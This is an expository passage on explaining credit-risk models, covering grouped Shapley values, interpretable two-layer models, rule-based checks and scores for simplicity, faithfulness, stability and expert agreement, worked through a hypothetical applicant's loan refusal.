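Grouping features also requires a choice about how to calculate Shapley values. One can calculate a value for every feature and add up the values within each group, or treat each group as a single player from the start. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) recommends the second approach, which applies the ordinary Shapley formula to groups instead of features and requires much less computation. Sorting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

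Jullum and colleagues proved that the two calculations agree if the model adds up separate contributions from each group and the features in different groups are statistically independent. Ruth's model meets the first condition, but the second would not hold if, for example, people in her area tended to have low savings. The first condition is enough for versions of the Shapley value that ignore such dependence.

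When a model does more than add up the effects of its features, recording the same data in a different way can change the group totals. *Why Groups Matter* gives an example in which a lender can record late payments either as the number under three months late and the number over three months late, or, equivalently, as the total number and the number over three months late. An applicant might have 40 payments over three months late and one other very serious risk factor, either of which alone would push the estimated probability of default from almost 0 to almost 1.

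With the first way of recording, the applicant has no payments under three months late, so that feature contributes nothing, and the 40 late payments and the other risk factor get 1/2 each. With the second way, the total and the number over three months late are both 40. Three features could now each push the probability to almost 1 alone, so each gets 1/3, and the two lateness features add up to 2/3, even though the applicant and the model's output are the same. Treating lateness as one player gives it 1/2 either way, which is a good reason to prefer that method when the groups matter to the reader.

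### What the totals gain and what they hide

Grouping gives Ruth's loan officer five items to read instead of eight, and it shortens the list much more for a model with hundreds of features. Group totals also show the combined effect of related features. If a model has six features about lateness, each may contribute too little to appear among the top reasons, even though lateness as a whole decided the case.

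Grouping loses information because opposite contributions cancel. Ignoring signs, Ruth's eight contributions add up to 4.5, but her five group totals add up to only 2.9, so more than a third of the movement in her score is hidden. Most of the loss is in capacity, where her good income (−0.5) offsets much of her heavy card use (+0.8). "Capacity +0.7" could also describe someone with a poor income and no card debt, who would need different advice.

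The grouped explanation no longer names her postcode, although no other feature cancels its effect. The 2019 assignment puts it under "conditions", which at +0.9 is the largest of her five totals. A loan officer could reasonably think this total reflects interest rates or the economy. Someone who expects postcodes to have no effect would see nothing to object to in the five totals. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that grouping can hide individual features of interest, but they think the benefits far outweigh this when there are many features.

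The totals also depend on debatable assignments. The 2019 team put lateness under capacity. Card utilisation could go under character, since it comes from the credit report and reflects how a person handles debt. Each choice changes Ruth's explanation:

| | Original grouping | Missed payment moved to capacity | Card utilisation moved to character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +0.8 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
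| Capacity | +0.7 | +1.8 | −0.1 |

Ruth's character total counts against her in two of the three groupings and in her favour in the third, and her capacity total also changes sign. The model and its prediction are the same in all three. The experts and the modeller need to agree on which features belong in each group before anyone compares these totals with what experts expect.

Grouping also doesn't help people catch data errors. Ruth can say whether she missed a payment eight months ago, but she can't confirm or deny "character +0.8". One remedy is to show the totals first and let the reader open each one to see its features.

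### Groups built into the model

The model in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, by Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, has this layered structure from the start. The team sorted the 23 HELOC features into ten groups of one to four related features, which they call subscales. One subscale covers delinquency, for example, and another covers how long the borrower's accounts have been open. Each subscale is a small model that estimates the probability of default from its own features alone:

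rₖ = σ(bₖ + the sum of points for the features in subscale *k*)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same conversion that gave Ruth's probability, and *bₖ* is a constant. A second layer combines the ten estimates into the final one:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The weights α can't be negative, so a higher risk on any subscale never lowers the final risk.

The team also built expected directions into the points. One HELOC feature is an outside risk score, where higher values are safer. An applicant gets 0.782 points for a score below 64, 0.748 more for one below 71, 0.595 more for one below 76 and 0.768 more for one below 81. Everyone with a recorded score also gets −1.094. A score of 33 meets all four conditions and gets a total of 1.799 points, while a score of 73 meets only the last two and gets 0.269. Training can change the points for each threshold but can't make them negative,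 so a lower score can never reduce the estimated risk.

Within each subscale, the curve σ flattens as points rise above 0. A rise from 0 to 1 takes the subscale's estimate from 0.50 to 0.73, but a rise from 1 to 2 takes it only to 0.88. A second piece of bad news about delinquency therefore adds less than the first. The modeller should ask experts whether they agree with that.

In tests on ten different splits of the data, the two-layer model classified 73.8% of applicants correctly on average. A version with the same constraints but no subscales reached 73.6%, and XGBoost at its best reached 73.2%. Results varied by about two percentage points between splits, so the grouping made no measurable difference to accuracy. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, the first write-up of the model, suggests that this is because every HELOC feature is meaningful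 by itself, and most algorithms perform about equally well on data like that. The result may not carry over to raw bank transactions.

To explain a decision, the software finds the two subscales that contribute most and then the two most important factors within each. For one demonstration applicant with an estimated risk of 95.2%, the top subscales were delinquency, with 1.973 points, and the age of accounts, with 1.947. The reader sees both the concept and the facts behind it, which Ruth's five totals don't offer. But one of this applicant's four factors was redundant. One factor was that the accounts were at most 48 months old on average, and another was that they were at most 69 months old, which follows from the first.

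The team derived the subscales from the dataset's description rather than using the Five Cs. The HELOC features come from credit reports, so they include plenty about character but almost nothing about income or savings. Grouping features under lenders' headings can't make up for information the lender hasn't collected. Experts at FICO evaluated the system and gave it an award, which is evidence that specialists found it sensible, but not that the explanations help anyone notice a wrong decision.

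### Checking predictions against written rules

Another way to use lenders' concepts is to write them as rules and compare each prediction with them. In *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs*, Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino (2025) trained a random forest on the German Credit data and wrote 15 rules about credit risk, such as that people with more than two existing loans are high-risk. Software checks whether a prediction follows from the rules and, if it does, turns the relevant rules into a plain-language explanation.

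Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino report that all 300 test predictions were consistent with the rules and that the system was 97% accurate, which is unusually high for this dataset. The perfect consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because the rules contradict one another. One rule classes young applicants with long loans as high-risk, while another says that anyone whose loan runs for more than 12 months is not. Both rules apply to a 22-year-old who wants a five-year loan, so the software can find a rule to support either decision. The researchers acknowledge that their system cannot handle conflicting rules.

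Some of the rules are also poor examples of what experts should expect. One favours applicants who are not foreign workers, and another favours certain combinations of sex and marital status. A third slightly favours applicants in the lowest job category, "contrary to conventional assumptions", which suggests that the rule came from patterns in the data and not from lenders. The explanations nevertheless present such reasons as "based on banking laws", and one cites an applicant's "stable family or marital status" as a reason for approval. A user study is planned.

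Even if a set of rules is sound and consistent, a prediction can agree with a rule that played no part in producing it. The rule that recent missed payments mean high risk would give a respectable reason for refusing Ruth credit, even if her lender's model did not use missed payments at all and refused her entirely because of her postcode.

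## Scores for the quality of an explanation

Researchers score explanations on five main properties. Only a faithfulness score is designed to detect a reason that sounds respectable but played no part in the decision.

| Property | What the score compares the explanation with | Typical procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Nothing | Count its parts |
| Faithfulness | The model's behaviour | Change the features it names and run the model again |
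| Stability | Other explanations of the same or a similar applicant | Repeat the explanation and compare the rankings |
| Agreement with experts | A recorded expert expectation | Count the features that both lists share |
| People's ratings | Readers' opinions | Ask readers to rate it and average the answers |

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Agreement with experts measures plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation seems to someone who knows the field.

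Some frameworks combine several properties. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, propose five dimensions for credit risk:

- Inherent interpretability: an analyst can understand the model's structure unaided.
- Global explanations: the explanations cover the model as a whole.
- Local explanations: they cover single decisions.
- Consistency: similar cases get similar explanations.
- Complexity: non-technical people can follow the result.

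Ye and Chen trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network on data from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lender with about 113,000 loans on record. They explained the models with SHAP and with LIME, a method that runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data and fits a simple linear model to the results. They recommend weighting local explanations more heavily for credit applications. However, they describe their five dimensions only in words, so two validators could easily score the same model differently. The dimensions do not include faithfulness, and Ye and Chen acknowledge that they did not compare the stability or fidelity of SHAP and LIME.

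### Simplicity

The simplest score for a counterfactual explanation is its sparsity, the number of features it changes. For example, an explanation changes only one feature if it advises Ruth to use less of her card limits.

Islam and colleagues devised a more elaborate score for their Five Cs model. It counts cognitive chunks, the units of information that a reader has to hold in mind:

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

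Here *Nᵢ* is the number of chunks that go into the model and *Nₒ* is the number in the explanation. *I* is the interaction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the features' effects depend on one another. The weights add up to 1 and are equal by default. With each weight at 0.333, the published scores break down like this:

| | 30 original features | Five Cs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
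| Input chunks | 0.333/30 = 0.0111 | 0.333/7 = 0.0476 | 0.0365 |
| Output chunks | 0.333/30 = 0.0111 | 0.333/5 = 0.0666 | 0.0555 |
| Interaction | 0.333 × (1 − 0.556) = 0.1479 | 0.333 × (1 − 0.5251) = 0.1581 | 0.0103 |
| E | 0.1701 | 0.2723 | 0.1023 |

The team reports this as a 60% improvement in explainability. About 90% of that improvement comes from the two terms that count chunks, since the interaction strength hardly changed.

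The formula doesn't depend on which features go into which group. An analyst who sorted the same seven features into five groups alphabetically would also get 0.2723, as long as the interaction strength stayed the same. Ruth's model has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so every grouping of her features into five gets 0.441, even if regrouping reverses the sign of her character total. The full list of eight features gets 0.416, so Ruth's explanation scores higher when it hides her postcode.

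Islam and colleagues add that applying SHAP to the original model would leave the score at 0.17, because SHAP doesn't reduce the number of chunks. But the explanation could list only the top five of the 30 values, which would raise the score by a third, to 0.226, if interaction stayed the same. This change would require no knowledge of lending.

The team counts chunks because the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can handle about seven pieces of information at once, give or take two. But the formula gives more credit for cuts below seven chunks than for cuts down to seven. Before weighting, going from 30 chunks to seven adds 0.11, while going from two to one adds 0.5. An explanation therefore scores best with a single part, such as "credit score too low". The team calls E a proxy measure, and it is best read as a measure of length.

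### Faithfulness

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by resetting some of an applicant's features, for instance to the average applicant's values, and running the model again. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses eight such criteria, three of which show the main approaches. Let *s(x)* be the model's score in favour of the decision it made.

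- **Infidelity** applies to feature attributions. The tester resets a set of features, adds up their attributions, subtracts the actual fall in *s*, and squares the difference. Infidelity is the average over many such sets, and lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is *s(x)* minus the score after resetting the features that the explanation names. Higher is better, because the named features should matter.
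- **Sufficiency** is *s(x)* minus the score after resetting everything except the named features. Lower is better, because the named features should be enough to support the decision.

Ruth's true contributions have an infidelity of 0 because her model just adds them up. Her lender could hide the postcode's effect by reporting its contribution as 0 and moving the 0.9 to debt-to-income, which becomes 1.3. If a tester resets one feature at a time, this explanation is wrong by 0.9 for each of these two features and right for the other six, so its infidelity is (0.81 + 0.81)/8, or about 0.20. But if the tester always resets postcode and debt-to-income together, the errors cancel and the false explanation gets a perfect 0. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of how the features were changed to compute it.

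The criteria can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high card utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither would have any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Suppose the refusal notice has room for two reasons:

| Reasons in the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
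|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Resetting utilisation removes the whole joint effect of 4, so the second notice does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping utilisation without the short history preserves none of that effect, so the first notice does better on sufficiency.

Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, which puts delinquency and inquiries at the top. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons given in refusal notices. If the utilisation figure were a data error, the notice would not prompt this applicant to check it, even though correcting it would lower the log-odds by more than correcting either listed feature. Resetting one feature at a time has a weakness in the opposite case, where either of two problems alone would trigger the same penalty. Fixing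 just one then changes nothing, so both score zero.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria test different claims about the model, and that a lender should justify its choice by the notice's purpose. They argue that US refusal notices should compare the applicant with someone near the approval threshold, because the notice has to show where the application fell short. The reference profile in the Wells Fargo illustration was at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. They leave the question of joint effects open, finding considerations on both sides.

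Easier tests exist, but more explanations pass them. The faithfulness score in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) is the share of cases in which changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. Ruth's explanation would pass with missed payment ranked first and loan-to-value last, whatever importance it gave her postcode.

When a language model turns attributions into prose, someone has to check the prose against them. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, propose three checks: every feature in the text was among those supplied, each has the right direction, and the text mentions the one with the largest attribution. They tried the checks on the case of an applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount. The credit model put the probability of default at 94%, mainly because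 of the size of the loan. The text left out the loan amount and explained the risk by the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, all of which had lowered the estimated risk. This single case from a small, older language model gives no error rate, but it shows that a fluent explanation can contradict the attributions it is based on and that software could detect this.

### Stability

One way to measure stability is to explain the same decision twice and correlate the two rankings of features. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. LIME uses random sampling, and two runs on unchanged data had a correlation of 0.944 in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). The version of SHAP for tree models uses no sampling, and it gave identical results when Thackshanaramana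 ran it ten times on the same input in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026).

Another way is to compare applicants who are nearly the same. If *x* and *x′* are two such applicants, a simple score is

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

which is the distance between their attributions divided by the distance between their applications. A large value means that a small difference between applicants produces a big difference in the reasons they get. Methods that repeat perfectly can still do badly here. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated explanations of a neural network on HELOC and on a bank's data. SHAP and LIME both scored below 0.50, which the paper treats as high instability, and DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, scored much higher.

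An unstable explanation can still be correct, because the model itself may be unstable. When Pratama and Tseng changed applicants' data by about 1%, their model's estimated probability of default changed by 7.8 percentage points on average. Faithful explanations of such a model should change too. Conversely, software that gave every applicant the reason "missed payment" would be perfectly stable, whether or not that reason was correct.

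Pratama and Tseng also report that income's contribution was positive about as often as negative, with the more common sign appearing in only 53% of the applicants they explained. They treat this mainly as a warning that the direction of a contribution can be unstable. But an attribution compares the applicant with an average, so a sensible model should give high earners one sign and low earners the other. A fairer test would be whether the sign varies among applicants with similar incomes.

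### Agreement with an expert's list

The most widely used agreement measures come from research on whether two explanation methods give the same answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they counted as disagreement. Most mentioned different top features, a different order or opposite directions, and nearly all thought the numbers themselves weren't comparable between methods. The team turned these answers into formulas. If *A* and *B* are the top *k* features in two explanations, then

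feature agreement = |A ∩ B| / k

which is the share of the top *k* that appears in both. The other measures add conditions about position and direction.

The same formulas work when an expert provides one of the lists. Suppose a specialist at the lender expects Ruth's top three factors to be missed payment, card utilisation and debt-to-income, all raising the risk. The model's top three are missed payment, postcode and card utilisation.

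| Measure | What a feature needs in order to count | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both lists | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | In both lists, same direction | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | In both lists, same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | In both lists, same position and direction | 1/3 |

Two of the three features match, but the third is Ruth's postcode, and without it she would get the loan. With her credit history in place of the postcode, all four scores would be the same, but the specialist might not have objected. These scores count mismatches but don't measure how much each one affects the decision or how strongly the expert objects to it.

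The scores also depend on *k*. Two random lists of three features out of eight share 3/8 of their entries on average, and lists of all eight always agree completely. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of features.

Rank correlation uses the whole ranking. Suppose the specialist ranks Ruth's features in this order: missed payment, card utilisation, debt-to-income, income, credit history, savings, loan-to-value, postcode. If *d* is the difference between a feature's two positions and *n* is the number of features, Spearman's formula is

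r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 44.5, and the postcode accounts for 36 of that because the model ranks it second and the specialist ranks it last. The correlation is 0.47. Leaving the postcode out of both rankings would raise it to 0.96. In Ruth's case, the correlation is far more informative than the top three. But it requires experts to rank every feature, and they may have no firm view about the order of the minor ones.

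Krishna and colleagues also define pairwise rank agreement, the share of pairs from a chosen set of features that both rankings put in the same order. This measure suits expectations such as "debt-to-income outweighs anything about location". Ruth's score for debt-to-income and postcode is 0.

### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The team then compared six methods on several datasets and found that they generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

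The newest figures for credit come from Pratama and Tseng, who compared SHAP and LIME using a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They ranked features by average importance across applicants. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. They agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features. LIME's most important feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

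An overlap of eight out of ten features is about two more than chance would produce, because the model has only 17 features after encoding and two random top tens would share about six. Two random top threes would share at least one feature nearly half the time. On this dataset, the methods agree least about the top few reasons, which are the ones a refused applicant sees.

SHAP and LIME agree more closely on some features. In *XALIGN* (2026), two versions of SHAP and LIME gave similar patterns on German Credit for the loan's duration, its amount and the state of the applicant's checking account. Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many methods compute different quantities, for example because they compare the applicant with different baselines, so there is no reason to expect the same answer from them.

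Reasons can also differ because the models differ. Thackshanaramana trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets, including German Credit and another credit dataset, and compared their SHAP explanations only where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5, and 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. Tree-based models agreed more with one another (0.68 on average) than with logistic regression (0.42). These figures cover many fields besides lending, but they fit the finding that Intuit's two best credit models often gave different reason codes. Explanations that disagree in this way may each be faithful to their own model.

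In *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Zhang, Chen and Tian (2025) use agreement between SHAP and LIME to score the interpretability of the model itself. They trained four models on 6,471 bond issuers, of which 50 defaulted, and averaged each feature's attributions separately for SHAP and LIME. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of averages, which is 1 if they are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Logistic regression scored 0.35, a decision tree 0.17, a random forest 0.14 and XGBoost −0.02. Zhang and colleagues note that this order matches the common belief that simpler models are more interpretable.

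The published attributions don't support that conclusion well. In the logistic regression, income growth has an average SHAP value of 23.5, while the next largest value has a magnitude of 3.7. Recalculating the score without income growth changes it from 0.35 to −0.49, which would make logistic regression the least interpretable of the four models, unless the other models' scores changed as much.

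The paper also checks whether the attributions have the signs that financial theory predicts, which is a form of agreement with experts. Under LIME, XGBoost has the expected sign for 12 of 16 features and logistic regression for only five. Under SHAP, the counts are nine and seven. XGBoost therefore agrees better with theory, although it does worst on agreement between methods. The signs are weak evidence, because the sign of a feature's average contribution across applicants can differ from the sign of its effect.

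### Do automatic scores match people's ratings?

Researchers often use automatic scores because studies with people are slow and expensive, which would be reasonable if the scores tracked what people think. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested seven such scores on 85 counterfactual explanations. The explanations came from models that predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous, how obese a person was and whether a patient had heart disease. The 167 participants, recruited online, saw an example about credit and then rated explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

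The seven automatic scores included sparsity, the total size of the changes, and the distance from the altered case to real cases in the training data. Only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating across all 85 explanations. The trust score is the altered case's distance to the nearest cases of any other class, divided by its distance to the nearest cases of its predicted class. Its correlation was 0.307, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1.

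Combining the scores didn't help predict the ratings. The team tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of model, and on average every kind did worse than guessing the mean rating. Several scores correlated with ratings for mushrooms and others with ratings for obesity, but none did for heart disease.

With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships within each subject. The direction of the correlations is also unclear. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the team didn't reverse it, a positive correlation means explanations with higher trust scores got worse ratings. Either way, none of these scores is a good substitute for asking people. Results for credit may differ from those for mushrooms, but a lender would need evidence of that before relying on the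 scores.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, as substitutes for human participants in adapted versions of five earlier studies. The studies covered improving a model, teaching people a task, deciding when to rely on AI advice, acting on advice after a loan refusal, and choosing films. For most of the studies, the researchers checked whether the language models ranked types of explanation in the same order as people had. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 over all models and studies. The best language model, GPT-5 mini, averaged 0.88 and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 0.31.

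Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one, so a single model could reach 0.5 by chance. The average over 14 models is stronger evidence, but the ranking of individual models is unreliable.

The loan study is the most relevant to Ruth. In the original study, people in Japan imagined that a lender had refused them and rated how willing they were to follow plans for getting approved. They tended to be less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes. Kenny and colleagues couldn't get the original materials, so they generated 200 plans for 39 refused applicants in the German Credit data and had each language model rate each plan from 1 to 7. The correlation between smaller changes and greater willingness ranged from 0.15 to 0.76 across models.

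A higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to people. No person rated these 200 plans, and the original study found only a moderate relationship, so a model at 0.76 may give more weight to the size of the changes than people do. The test also covers only willingness to follow advice. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside studies with people, for example to narrow down candidate explanations. They warn that the rankings are fragile when explanation types differ only slightly in their effect on people.

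Even real people's ratings record only what readers think of an explanation. Ruth's loan officer might give top marks to a reason that is plausible but false. To learn whether an explanation helps the officer notice a wrong refusal, researchers have to run a separate test in which people check decisions.

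## Does agreement with experts show that a classifier reasons well?

Suppose a loan officer reads an explanation of Ruth's refusal and finds only reasons that a credit specialist would accept. It is natural to conclude that the model reasoned well, but that conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. The experts' expectation is right.
3. The explanation shows everything that mattered to the decision.
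4. If the model and the experts agree on which features matter, they also agree on how to use them.

Therefore, the classifier's reasoning is sound.

Each premise is true in some cases, but the conclusion no longer follows if any one of them is false.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

For a model like Ruth's, the premise that the explanation is faithful is easy to defend, because the explanation can simply list the eight contributions. For more complicated models, a validator can run faithfulness tests. But faithfulness is separate from plausibility, and a reader who sees only the explanation can judge only plausibility. There are four combinations:

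| | Plausible to a credit expert | Implausible to a credit expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model refuses an applicant because of four recent missed payments, and the explanation names them | The model adds 0.9 to Ruth's log-odds for her postcode, and the explanation lists it |
| **Unfaithful** | The model adds 0.9 for Ruth's postcode, but the explanation attributes it to her debt-to-income ratio | The model lowers Ruth's risk because of her good income, but a software error reverses the sign, so the explanation gives her income as a reason for refusal |

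A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the most dangerous kind, because nobody has a reason to look further. An implausible and unfaithful explanation wastes time, because an expert would blame the model for a fault in the explanation software.

A faithful explanation of a bad model should look wrong to an expert. Ruth's accurate explanation matches only two of the specialist's top three features, and its rank correlation with the specialist's list is 0.47. Moving the postcode's 0.9 to debt-to-income makes the explanation false, but raises the match to all three features and the correlation to 0.92. A lender that chose explanation software by these scores would favor software that hides a model's faults, perhaps without anyone intending it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can satisfy domain experts while the model relies on a forbidden feature.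 Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* that the provider of an explanation often has interests opposed to the recipient's.

Agreement is evidence of sound reasoning only to the extent that a flawed model would have produced disagreement. Suppose 80% of the models a validator sees are sound, and 90% of sound models produce plausible explanations. If only 30% of flawed models do so, a plausible explanation raises the chance that a model is sound from 80% to 92%:

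0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

If the software makes 90% of flawed models look plausible too, the chance stays at 80%, and the validator has learned nothing.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models learn from a lot of text about lending, so they can write a reasonable refusal letter without using the attributions. To find out whether a letter reflects the classifier's reasoning or only what analysts would usually say, researchers need cases where the two differ.

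Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found such cases in the German Credit data. They trained a random forest and selected 100 applicants it would refuse. Five language models received each applicant's details and the three largest SHAP values, with their signs, and wrote an explanation. Having no checking account, no savings or unknown savings, or a "critical" credit history sounds bad, but in this forest each lowered the estimated risk. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did 80–94% of the time.

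Over all the features they explained for German Credit, the models gave the right direction at very different rates:

| Language model | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% |

Across this and three other datasets, 86% of the errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The researchers call the typical error a "plausible falsehood". At least 90% of the time, the letters correctly stated the applicants' own details, which are the points a customer could check.

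GPT-4o mini also tended to put the checking account first, whatever its SHAP value. The account was actually the top feature for fewer women than men, so the top feature in the letters was correct for 90% of men but only 65% of women. Leaving sex and other protected traits out of the prompt didn't generally fix such gaps, because the errors came from other details that differ between groups.

Without any attributions, a language model can only guess which features mattered most to a classifier. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the details and estimated risks of 500 borrowers from the lender LendingClub and asked for the four most important of 24 features. Picking at random would get 17% right on average. The language models got 10–23% right for an XGBoost model and 6–20% for a logistic regression.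 Two worked examples in the prompt raised the best results to 38% for XGBoost and 52% for logistic regression. Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models were probably relying on general ideas about credit.

When the researchers supplied the correct ranking, the language models copied it with only one wrong feature name in 3,000 runs. This is encouraging, but the task required only an ordered list, without prose or the direction of each feature's effect. Van den Bulck and colleagues' results show that models can make errors when they have to explain what such a list means.

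Some researchers use a language model as the credit risk classifier and then have it give its reasons. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats such reasons as "unverified rationales" and compares them with SHAP values. The predictions may also be weak, and sensible reasons do not improve them. Four small open models in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.67 for loan repayment, where 0.5 is chance.

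The best reply to these results is that the errors are avoidable. The most expensive models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study were the most faithful, and software can compare the directions in a letter with the attributions before anyone sends it. Pratama and Tseng recommend using a fixed template when a letter fails this check. Without the check, readers can't treat a letter's fluency as evidence about the classifier.

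### Are the experts right?

The best evidence for experts' expectations is Koklev's finding that models lose little accuracy when they are constrained to follow the expected directions. But directions are only one kind of expectation, and experts who disagree about a feature can't all be right. If experts share a mistake or an old prejudice, a model that has learned it will agree with them perfectly.

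An expert can also be right that a feature is unrelated to default and still be wrong to object when a model uses it. Suppose a lender records card balances on the day an application arrives, and balances normally rise until payday. The day of the month has nothing to do with default, but a model can predict default better by using the day to correct the balances. A faithful attribution will then give the day some weight, and an expert who expects it to have no effect would be objecting to a sensible calculation.

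The remedy is to test the experts' expectation as well as the model. Here, a test on loan records would show that the model predicts default better when it uses the day than when it doesn't.

### What an explanation leaves out

Short explanations are easier to read, and most of what they omit is minor, but the omissions add up. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, the top four features accounted for an average of 72.3% of an applicant's total attribution, so a letter based on them would leave out more than a quarter of it on average. The lender could at least warn the reader by reporting the share left out.

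A feature that stands in for another is harder to deal with. Pratama and Tseng's model uses the loan's grade, a rating given before the model runs. Grade was the second most important feature, while a previous default on the applicant's record came sixteenth out of 17. In a logistic regression on the same data, a previous default was one of the three strongest signs of risk. The researchers think that the grade already reflects the applicant's credit history, so the default adds little to the more complex model. A refusal letter would name the grade and leave out the default. The letter would describe the model accurately, but an applicant whose record wrongly showed a default would not learn what to dispute.

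Correlated features can also preserve an effect that a lender believes it has removed. Suppose Ruth's lender drops the postcode and retrains the model, and six other features that vary by area, such as the car dealer's address and the branch where she applied, together contribute the same 0.9. Each adds only 0.15, so her top four features are missed payment, card utilisation, income and debt-to-income, all with the expected signs. An expert would find nothing wrong, yet her log-odds are still 0.2 and the lender still refuses the loan. Adding up the attributions of all location features would reveal the 0.9, but only if someone recognised that all six vary by area.

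A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected trait, such as sex or ethnic origin. If the trait itself is not an input, it gets no attribution, however closely the other inputs correlate with it. *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on a Bank of England staff blog, gives the example of the Apple Card in 2019. Gender was not an explicit input, yet women appeared to receive lower credit limits than similar men. An attribution would have given gender no weight whether or not women were treated unfairly.

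Lenders can also look for proxies by comparing approval and repayment rates between groups, or by training a second model to predict the protected trait from the credit model's inputs. Both tests need data on the trait, which a lender may not have. A correlation with the trait doesn't by itself prove that a feature is improper, since incomes also differ between groups and experts expect income to count.

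### Agreement on features and on how to use them

A feature attribution gives the direction and size of each feature's contribution as well as the feature's name, so experts can compare all three with what they expect. For an additive model like Ruth's, a validator can also inspect how each feature's contribution changes over the feature's whole range. In such a model, agreement about which features matter can come close to agreement about how they are used.

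An explanation of one applicant's decision may reveal very little about how a complex model treats other applicants. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and that counterfactual explanations are uninformative when it could be any differentiable function. Both methods become informative for suitably simple models, such as trees of limited depth. So a lender that wants to draw conclusions from explanations has a good reason to restrict the model.

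The decision can be wrong even if experts agree with every contribution, because the contributions are added to a base that may itself be wrong. Ruth's model uses a base of −1.7. If the correct base were −2.4, her log-odds would be −0.5 and her probability of default 0.38, and the lender should approve the loan. Experts could endorse all eight contributions without noticing that the base was wrong. Such errors are realistic. Pratama and Tseng's model, for example, had a calibration error of 0.117, more than twice their limit of 0.05. To find such errors, a validator has to compare estimated probabilities with how often borrowers actually default.

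### Can an explanation prove that one decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that, for three common kinds of explanation, a conflict between the explanation and a correct expectation does not prove the decision wrong.

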